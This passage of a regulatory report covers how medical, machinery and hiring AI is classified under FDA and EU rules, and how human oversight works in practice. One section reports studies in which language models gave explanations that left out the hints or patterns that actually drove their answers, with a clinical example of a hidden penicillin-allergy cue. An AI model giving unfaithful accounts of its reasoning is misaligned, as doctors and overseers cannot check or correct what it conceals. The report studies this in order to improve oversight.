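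Both versions are devices in the United States. The FDA's examples include software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. The agency reasons that this software fails the third or fourth criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. If the software also analyses a stream of readings from a bedside monitor, it fails the first criterion too.

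The FDA's argument about time applies much better to the network than to the score. Nobody can review 60 interacting inputs at a bedside, but a doctor can quickly check three numbers. The supplier could also argue that the statute contains no time limit and that the guidance isn't binding. However, there is a good reason to regulate even the score, because a transparent formula only helps a doctor check an alarm that has sounded. If a nurse enters the wrong breathing rate and no alarm sounds, nothing prompts anyone to recompute the score.

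The result changes if the software no longer monitors patients. Under a separate policy on medical apps, the FDA does not enforce the device rules for simple calculators in routine clinical use. A page where a doctor types in the three qSOFA values and reads the total would probably qualify. It would use the same formula, but the doctor would decide when to check for sepsis.

In the EU, both versions are in the same class because transparency plays no part in Rule 11. The IMDRF says that the transparency of the inputs does not influence the category, although manufacturers should consider it when managing risk. The class depends on how the supplier describes the alarm. If the supplier says it identifies early signs of sepsis for a doctor to investigate, it drives management in a critical condition and belongs in Class IIb. If the supplier says it diagnoses sepsis, it belongs in Class III.

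Read literally, Rule 11 points to class III whether the supplier says the software "detects" or "flags for review", because a patient may die if a doctor relies on an alarm that fails to sound. The coordination group's grid is more lenient but does not bind the courts. A cautious supplier would ask a notified body about the wording early, because the two descriptions may put identical code in different classes.

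Neither regime's classification measures how well the alarm works. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Premarket review is meant to find such weaknesses, and a learned model can pass it, as Prenosis's machine learning product Sepsis ImmunoScore did when the FDA authorised it in April 2024.

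Reviewability matters more when the doctor has time to examine the advice. Suppose the supplier's software instead estimates, weeks before a planned operation, a patient's risk of sepsis in the following 90 days. In the United States, a published score would probably go unregulated, and the network could too if its inputs have established relevance and the supplier explains enough about its data and reasoning. In the EU, both versions are in class IIa if the estimate only informs planning.

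### Degrees of autonomy in medical equipment

The US exemption and Rule 11 mainly concern software that provides information. For machines that also act on patients, the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC TR 60601-4-1 in 2017. This technical report covers electrical medical equipment with a "degree of autonomy" and gives manufacturers guidance on managing its risks and designing it for users. It does not set requirements or assign equipment to legal classes.

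The report treats autonomy as the capacity to monitor, generate options, select one and carry it out with little or no operator intervention. These functions are close to the four that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated in 2000. A manufacturer can describe who performs each one and then examine what could go wrong when control passes between the person and the machine. If a robot drills bone along a planned path, for example, the manufacturer has to find out whether the surgeon would see the drill drift in time to stop it.

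A device's degree of autonomy does not necessarily match its level of risk. A pacemaker runs for years without anyone approving each pulse, while a remotely controlled robot that makes no decisions can still cut an artery if a joint sticks. This is a good reason to use the report as an input to risk management rather than a replacement for it.

EU law gives some weight to autonomy. Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it manages the patient. The coordination group's draft applies this to depression software that adapts therapy based on its own assessment. If a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing the software's output, the software is in class IIa, two classes lower. Public defibrillators, however, are explicitly listed in class III, whether or not a bystander has to press the button.

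Surgical robots have had less autonomy than their name suggests. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They graded them on a five-level scale:

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assists while the surgeon keeps control | 42 |
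| 2 | Carries out a specific task that the surgeon starts | 4 |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Makes and carries out decisions with little or no human control | 0 |

The FDA's records identified only two of the 49 as using machine learning, although more of the manufacturers claimed to use it in their marketing. The agency did not assign these levels, and manufacturers can get clearance without stating one.

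Research robots have gone further since those counts were made. In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported on SRT-H, a system that learned from videos of surgery and accepts corrections in plain language. It successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without a human taking control. The gallbladders had been removed from the pigs, and dead tissue does not bleed or move with breathing, so the system is far from being a cleared product. But a future version that chose each step itself would be at level 4 or above, where the review found no cleared robots.

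### Whether a language model's reasons can be reviewed

A large language model can give fluent reasons for almost any recommendation. Suppose a doctor enters the notes of a patient with pneumonia, and the model recommends an antibiotic, gives three reasons and links to a guideline. This resembles one of the FDA's examples of software it will not regulate, a program that recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. The doctor can open the guideline and compare it with the patient's record.

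A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Developers have since replaced these models, and neither study was about medical care, but a developer who relies on a newer model's explanations should have to show that they are more faithful.

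How much this matters legally depends on what "basis" means. If it means the evidence that supports the recommendation, the antibiotic recommendation passes as long as the guideline is real and applies to the patient. Doctors also sometimes reach a conclusion by instinct and find the reasons afterwards, and their colleagues can still judge those reasons. If "basis" instead means what actually led the software to its answer, the doctor cannot review it by reading the model's explanation.

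The FDA's guidance supports both readings. The FDA asks for published sources and descriptions of studies, which concern evidence. It also says doctors benefit from understanding how the logic was applied to the patient, and it criticises the mammogram software for not revealing the variables that influenced its advice. For qSOFA, the two readings give the same answer because the three inputs are both the evidence and the cause of the result.

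The second reading protects patients better, because a doctor can check the reasons given but not the ones left out. The pneumonia patient's notes might contain an earlier doctor's mistaken suspicion of a penicillin allergy. The model avoids penicillin because of that suspicion, but its explanation cites only the patient's age and symptoms. Every stated reason is true, so the doctor finds nothing wrong and the patient gets a worse drug.

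Developers can test for this by removing the remark about the allergy, rerunning the model and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Repeating this for many patients and many kinds of detail would show how often the explanations omit something important. Such tests would be better evidence of reviewability than a well-written explanation, although they cannot cover every remark a doctor might type.

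Reviewability works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with the drug's label in a minute. Checking a rare diagnosis drawn from a 200-page record might require reading the whole record, in which case the software would save little time. Most doctors would skip some of the reading and begin to rely primarily on the software.

### How regulators have treated language models

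When the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, it did not explain how it would treat chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated referral letters, and it offered no new policy for consumer tools such as symptom checkers, according to Covington. The agency's digital health advisory committee had discussed generative AI in mental health products in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, experts wanted the agency to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from those that a clinician prescribes and oversees.

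The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI on 18 August. The paper is not even draft guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it, on topics including risk, competency-based evaluation, monitoring after sale and AI agents. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt the approaches it discusses.

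The paper proposes assessing risk on two axes, how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The second resembles the IMDRF's scale of seriousness. The first gives more weight to the human's share of the work, which suits software that might order a test as well as suggest one. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to keep software that is not legally a device out of the framework.

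Companies that build a medical product on someone else's model may know little about the model's training. Another idea is for the model's developer to give the FDA a confidential file to consult when it reviews the product. The file would not authorise any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove safety and effectiveness, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The file could help the agency's reviewers considerably, but it would not help the product meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor using the product cannot see it.

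The FDA had received hundreds of comments when the comment period closed on 19 October 2026, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The agency plans to use them to write future guidance. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Doctors and patients who already ask chatbots about symptoms are therefore using products that the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

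EU bodies have mostly applied their existing rules. Under the coordination group's 2025 draft, a simple search of records is not a medical device, but a search using natural language processing can be one if it contributes to a medical purpose. A language model that finds and summarises the evidence for a particular patient's treatment would probably qualify, and Rule 11 would then put it in class IIa or higher. The German maker of Prof. Valmed, a language-model assistant for doctors, announced in 2025 that it had obtained CE certification for the product in class IIb.

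The EU approach avoids the argument over what "basis" means, because good explanations do not exempt a product from assessment. It also gives developers less reason to make their software easy to check. A manufacturer still has to show that the product performs as claimed, which is harder for a model that may answer the same question differently when a doctor rephrases it. Updates to the underlying model are another difficulty, which the FDA partly addresses by approving some planned changes in advance.

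### The proposed revision of the EU rules

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the EU's medical device rules. The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 so that software starts in class I and moves up depending on how serious the patient's condition is. Some low-risk software could then avoid assessment by a notified body. The sepsis alarm would probably stay in a high class, because sepsis is critical under any reasonable definition.

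The Commission also proposed moving medical device law from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, as legislators did for machinery in July 2026. The consequences would be similar to those for machinery. Patients would depend on the Commission to write most of the requirements for high-risk AI into device law, and the duties that the Act gives to deployers could stop applying to hospitals.

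The two changes would reinforce each other. A device's high-risk status under the AI Act depends partly on whether a notified body must assess it, so a more lenient Rule 11 would reduce the Act's reach even without the move to Section B. Until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a text, the present Rule 11 applies and medical devices remain in Section A.

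## Deciding whether an AI system is high-risk

Once a company has established that its software is an AI system, it has to work out whether the system is high-risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act. A system can fall into this class in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in goods that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Article 6(2) covers AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring loan applicants or choosing whom to hire.

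The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate both routes with dozens of examples. They are not binding, and the law has changed since the Commission published them in May 2026.

### The product route

An AI system is high-risk under the product route if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

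The sepsis alarm that uses a neural network is itself a medical device that a notified body must assess, so it is high-risk. People wrote the whole rule for the alarm that adds up three qSOFA points, so it is almost certainly not an AI system and Article 6 does not apply to it.

Much of the AI in lifts, boilers and machines is only a component, so its class depends on what "safety component" means. The European Parliament and Council amended the definition, in Article 3(14), in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it passes either of two tests:

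- **Purpose:** its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- **Failure:** its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The provider largely controls the result of the purpose test, because an assessor applies it by reading the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. For the failure test, the assessor examines how the product is built and what happens when the AI fails. The robot's stop camera passes the purpose test, and the European Commission uses a nearly identical system as its example for machinery.

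Legislators thought the old definition could make too many systems high-risk. Under Recital 7 of the amendment, a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of such tasks, so automating a task is not enough to make a system a safety component. Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its provider calls it a convenience.

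### A gas burner, a heating schedule and a lift door

One of the European Commission's examples is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI system is a safety component if the appliance is built so that a failure of the system could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire.

The manufacturer could add a conventional sensor that shuts off the gas when combustion is poor, whatever the AI commands. A failure of the AI would then usually just leave the house cold. The Commission requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility, but it sets no threshold. If the AI chose a dangerous mixture once in 10,000 hours of burning, and the sensor missed one in 1,000 of those errors, a single boiler would produce carbon monoxide once in 10 million hours. A million boilers that each burn for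 1,000 hours a year would do so about 100 times a year. An assessor could reasonably decide that the risk is theoretical for one household but becomes real across the country.

The Commission contrasts the burner with software that learns a household's habits and schedules the heating to save energy. If the software fails, people are uncomfortable or pay a higher bill, so it passes neither test. But the Commission accepts that a thermostat is a safety component if its failure could cause more than discomfort, and mentions children and vulnerable users. By that reasoning, the scheduling software could be a safety component in some homes, because turning off the heating on a freezing night could seriously harm a frail 90-year-old.

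The July amendment also left a gap for property damage. Suppose the scheduler lets an empty house freeze and a pipe bursts. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. The provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes its scheduler from the high-risk category and that no other provision puts it back. Recital 7 mentions property, so the omission may be accidental, but a court would have to decide.

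In the lift example, an AI system times the closing of the doors and detects obstacles. Its provider may describe its purpose as efficient operation, but it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. Under this failure test, nobody needs to argue about the provider's description, although detecting a person in a closing door already sounds like a safety function.

The Commission counts false negatives as failures, so a door detector that runs exactly as built but misses a child's hand has failed. The usual reliability calculations for machine controls would not count this miss as a failure.

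The failure test can also cover components that machinery law treats as ordinary. The packing robot's picking camera is on neither list in the Machinery Regulation, but it may still be a safety component under the AI Act if a bad grip could injure someone. It would be high-risk only if the product it belongs to also needed outside assessment.

### What counts as requiring outside assessment

EU laws on gas appliances and lifts always require a notified body to take part in the assessment, so the dangerous burner optimiser and the lift door system are both high-risk. Some other laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The European Commission still treats these products as requiring outside assessment, because manufacturers could otherwise avoid the high-risk class by choosing self-assessment.

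Manufacturers had the opposite worry, that the high-risk label would force them to hire a notified body. The European Parliament and Council made clear in July that it does not. A manufacturer that could assess its own product before can still do so, as long as it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

That option is not yet usable because it needs standards on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers the provider's quality management.

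A new Article 6(1c) excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. For example, a connected toy or thermostat does not become high-risk just because an outside assessor must check that its radio causes no interference.

### The uses in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count. For example, the list includes software that evaluates job candidates or scores a person's creditworthiness, but not software that tracks an employer's reputation online or scores a company's creditworthiness. The Commission can add or remove uses under certain conditions.

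Whether a use is listed as high-risk does not depend on how much of the work a human does, although that largely determines a car feature's SAE level. The European Commission explains that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to be involved. A bank's credit scoring remains a listed use even if an employee approves every score. Article 14 requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight removed a system from the class.

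### Work that does not influence the decision

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. Recital 53 describes material influence as an effect on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates with examples like these:

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
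| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the level applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Replacing its solution with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding where completed benefit checks differ from earlier ones | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
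| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to do in the case |

The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

This is the closest the AI Act comes to a test of whether a system exercises judgment. The Commission's main dividing line is whether the system evaluates the case, for instance by making a "value judgement" about data relevant to the decision. The technique does not matter, so a small regression that ranks applicants cannot be exempt, even though a large neural network that turns handwriting into text can be. Machinery law takes nearly the opposite approach by singling out safety components that use machine learning.

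A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how well they will do a job is. Little hiring or lending software can therefore qualify for the exemption, because most of it is meant to evaluate individuals.

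A system can be high-risk because it profiles people other than those the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for unusual hiring decisions and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them. It is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A similar audit of anonymised hiring records is exempt. The distinction is less clear for an example in Recital 53, a system that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading, because reporting that a teacher marks inconsistently is hard to separate from evaluating that teacher's work.

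A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. In July legislators removed the summary of the provider's reasoning from the database entry. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a rejected job applicant who looks up the software will learn less about why it is exempt.

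### Sorting job applications

Suppose an employer uses software that lists job applications by time of arrival. People defined this rule completely, so the software is not an AI system and Article 6 does not apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI, which is too broad if taken literally because it would include this software.

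Suppose the applications arrive as emails and scanned letters, and a neural network finds the name and date in each one, then lists the applications by date. This is an AI system used in recruitment. The European Commission's closest examples are a tool that sorts school applications by level and one that organises information from CVs in a searchable database. Both are exempt, so the date sorter should be too, as long as it does not grade or hide any applications.

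The order can still affect who gets the job. If a recruiter reads the first 100 applications and stops, the 300th applicant has no chance. But the date is not an assessment of the applicant, and the recruiter chose to stop. Reading errors are a more serious problem. If the deadline is 5 June and the network reads "1 June" as "7 June", the applicant may be rejected for being late. The Commission's exempt tool for checking professional accreditations refers problems to staff, and a date sorter should likewise refer every application that appears to be late.

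The vendor then adds a button that sorts applicants by predicted fit. A model trained on past employees' records estimates how well each applicant would perform, and the software lists the highest estimates first. Annex III expressly covers evaluating candidates. The ranking evaluates each applicant, so it is neither a narrow procedural task nor a preparatory one. It is also profiling, which rules out the exemption in any case.

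The recruiter's freedom to ignore the ranking does not change the classification. The Commission classifies a very similar matching tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. If most past employees were men, the model may rank women lower, and a recruiter who works down the list may never reach them.

Adding the button can change the status of the whole product. The Commission assesses linked parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision, so the date sorter keeps its exemption only if it is separable from the ranking. The vendor would not need a notified body, however, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that can require one.

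Sorting by years of experience is a harder case. The network extracts a fact from each CV, but the software then puts the longest careers first, which treats experience as merit. The Commission considers a tool high-risk if it shortlists people by criteria that recruiters set, including years of experience. It also suggests that software may be outside the listed use if it only displays an unaltered employment history. A vendor could show the years in a column and let the recruiter sort it by clicking the heading. The list would be identical, so whether the tool is high-risk may depend on a small choice in screen design.

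### Intended purpose or capability

The date sorter and the fit ranker could run on the same language model. Under Annex III, a product's risk class depends on which of the two tasks the provider intends it to do.

An intended-purpose test gives providers some certainty. They must classify a system before selling it, when they know what they intend it for but not everything customers will find it can do. The test is also more proportionate than one based on capability. Almost any current language model can rank CVs if someone pastes them in, so a capability test would put translation tools and meeting summarisers in the same class as hiring software.

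Purpose can also be a better guide to harm than capability. The European Commission excludes from the high-risk category a tool that compares an applicant's CV with a job advertisement and suggests improvements to the applicant. An employer's tool that makes the same comparison to score candidates is high-risk. Applicants can ignore bad advice, but they may be denied an interview because of a bad score.

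The main objection is that the provider writes the description that determines the class. A vendor could sell its ranking tool as a "document organiser". The European Commission responds that the description must be consistent across all the provider's materials, and that a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't suffice if the examples or marketing promote a high-risk use. It takes the same approach to general-purpose systems. This approach works well against a vendor whose brochure contradicts its contract, but less well against one that keeps its materials consistent and profits from customers who use the tool to rank applicants anyway. An employer that changes the tool's purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties, although it probably knows much less about the model than the provider does.

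The product route deals with this problem through the failure test, which applies regardless of what the provider intended. Annex III has no equivalent test, so a tool that damages people's job prospects is not high-risk if its intended purpose includes no listed use.

The European Parliament and Council have used capability as a criterion elsewhere in the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, systems whose design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. A tester can check for this result by trying to produce the images.

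That approach suits a specific output with hardly any legitimate use. Ranking is different, because people also rank suppliers, songs and search results, and a model blocked from ranking anything would be much less useful. Authorities could apply a narrower test based on features built for a listed use. If a product has a button for uploading CVs and a column of candidate scores, they could treat it as hiring software regardless of how its manual describes it. This would make it harder to avoid the rules through careful wording, without classifying every model that can rank as high-risk.

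### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them, mainly because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research, European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

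Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A vendor that releases its fit ranker in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

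The Commission's guidelines were also late. The Commission missed a deadline in February 2026, as Duball (2026) notes in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and published a draft on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). As of early December, it did not appear to have adopted the final version.

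The draft already contains the postponed dates, but it quotes the old definition of a safety component and does not cover Articles 6(1a) to 6(1c). Its conclusions about the burner, the heating schedule and the lift doors should still hold, because its list of functions that are not safety functions closely resembles the one in Recital 7. Its conclusion about the burst pipe is less certain. The draft treats an optimiser as a safety component if it poses a danger to property alone, and the Commission will have to decide whether that is still right under Article 6(1b).

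## Choosing human oversight and checking that it works

A product's class largely determines what supervision it needs in use. The table compares the supervisor's role under the machinery, driving, medical and AI rules.

| Classification | Who supervises | What they must see | What they can stop or change | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional safety device, such as a light curtain | Nobody in particular | Nothing about individual stops | The machine, by emergency stop | Versions of any safety software |
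| Machine with self-evolving safety software | Whoever the factory chooses | The machine's planned actions | The machine's behaviour, to keep it safe | Safety-related decisions for a year, software versions for five |
| Mobile machine without a driver | A remote supervisor | Alerts, and the working area before a command | Stop it, start it or move it to safety | Versions of any safety software |
| SAE Level 2 feature | The driver | The road, at all times | Everything, by taking over | None under J3016 |
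| SAE Level 3 feature | A person ready to take over | Requests to take over and obvious faults | Everything, by taking over | None under J3016 |
| Exempt US clinical software | A health professional | The basis of each recommendation | Their own decision about the patient | None under the exemption |
| High-risk AI system in the EU | People the deployer assigns | The system's limits and the meaning of its output | Any output, or the whole system | Automatic logs of events |
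| Remote biometric identification in the EU | At least two people, with exceptions | Each match | Any action based on the match | The same logs, including who verified the match |

Every class in the table except conventional safety devices relies on a person to some extent, but the rules mostly just describe that person's role. The AI Act goes furthest by requiring that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", though it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

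### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the oversight rules for high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendments did not change it, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that this requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority.

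Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It is particularly meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Machinery law sets a similar order, in which the manufacturer first designs out hazards, then adds guards, and only then warns the operator about the remaining risks.

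Paragraph 3 requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A vendor of hiring software could build a screen that hides an applicant's predicted score until the recruiter has read the CV, and could tell employers how many applications one recruiter can properly review in a day.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

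- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A stop button suits a robot arm but does little for applicants whom a hiring tool has already rejected. The employer also needs to keep their applications and be able to reverse the decision. Turning off a sepsis alarm could be dangerous unless nurses go back to checking patients for sepsis themselves.

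Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the clause on automation bias is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that Article 14 puts the duty on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but heavy workloads and a poor working environment also cause the bias, and the deployer controls those. A provider may also try to comply by just adding a paragraph to the manual, so they argue that courts should read the clause as requiring measures that actually make the bias less likely.

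Either reading would be hard to enforce. One wrongly accepted output does not prove bias, and people can detect a pattern only if they know the right answers, which may not exist in hiring. Strong warnings can also make people reject good outputs.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces at a stadium gate with a list of banned fans. The stadium may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Recital 73 allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those areas can lead to someone being detained.

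If each person misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 9% of false matches will get past both. But a strong resemblance may well fool both people, and then the second check adds little. "Separately" should at least mean that the second person does not know the first one's answer, though Article 14 does not state this explicitly.

Standards may eventually add detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

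### Designing the oversight

A designer should first find the decisions that matter, which are easy to overlook when the system appears to do nothing. If a hiring tool ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter reads the top 30, the most serious mistakes are probably among the other 270. Reviewers therefore need a random sample of the cases the system passed over.

The next step is to work out how much time a person has to intervene. A robot arm that moves at 1 metre per second reaches a worker half a metre away in half a second, before a supervisor could notice the danger and press a button, whereas a recruiter may have several days. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each decision, a human on the loop, who monitors and handles exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.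 Hiring can use the first arrangement, and driverless warehouse trucks can use the second. Only the third is realistic for the robot's stop camera, so a person reviews the camera's misses and slows the arm or fences it off if there are too many.

Reviewers also need enough information to disagree with the system's output. A recruiter who sees only "fit: 82" can accept the number or guess. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers see the system's confidence, the factors behind its output and its limits when they make a decision. Information the system never had, such as from an interview or a phone call to the applicant, may help more, because a reviewer with only the system's inputs mostly repeats its work.

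Finally, the reviewer needs real authority to override the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for an employer, including who is responsible for oversight and whether the overseers have had enough training to recognise the risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that the training should include outputs known to be wrong, and that overriding the system should not harm anyone's career. A recruiter who has a target of 60 applications a day and must write half a page to justify each override will rarely override the system. Asking for a one-line reason instead would take less work and still leave a useful record.

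*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) addresses what to do when effective oversight is impossible. The designer can sometimes change the task, for instance by slowing the arm or delaying rejection letters for a week. If no change gives a person a realistic chance to intervene, the system has to be safe enough without human intervention, or the company should not use it.

### Ten thousand outputs a day

Suppose software at a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who checks every claim and catches 70% of the errors will correct 35 and miss 15.

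One person could not really review all these claims, because an eight-hour day would allow less than three seconds for each. At 30 seconds per claim, the review would require about 83 hours of work, or more than ten full-time staff.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so a catch rate alone is poor evidence that oversight works. If they overturn 1% of the 9,950 correct decisions, they create about 100 new errors a day, nearly three times as many as they fix. If all errors are equally serious, the review does more good than harm only when reviewers overturn fewer than about 0.35% of correct decisions.

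The developer then improves the software so that only 5 claims a day are wrong.

| Case | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Caught | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original software | 50 | 70% | 35 | 15 |
| Improved, reviewers as alert as before | 5 | 70% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Improved, reviewers less alert | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| Improved, reviewers barely looking | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The new software is better in every case, even if the reviewers stop paying attention altogether. But an agency that still assumes a 70% catch rate may expect 1.5 errors a day to get through when the true figure is 4.5. In the last row, the staff read 20,000 claims for every error they catch, and one wrong override in that time cancels the benefit.

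Experimental evidence suggests that people catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in artificial images that resembled baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

The agency can measure its staff's catch rate by planting errors, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. If the staff catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 60% and 78%. However, planting 100 errors a day raises the daily total from 5 to 105, which may itself keep people alert, so the measured rate may hold only while the planting continues. The agency also has to remove every planted error before it affects a claimant.

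### People who watch automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. One of these is watching for rare faults, which people do badly. The operators also get less practice at running the process by hand, so they may lack the skill to take over when the automation fails.

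In a 2010 review of the experimental evidence, Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. If so, a provider that only warns users about the bias does little to reduce it, and the second person in a biometric check may share it.

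People supervising an automated system can watch a hazard appear and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable driving system on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. They had received reminders to supervise or explicit instructions about the system's limits.

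Drivers' habits also change over time. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed 20 volunteers who drove cars with partial automation for a month. Those whose car could also steer itself within its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The group was small, but the result suggests that a carmaker should test drivers after weeks of use as well as on the first day. It also supports the concern behind NHTSA's Tesla investigations that a driver can be responsible for supervision without being able to do it well.

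### Experiments on decisions with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

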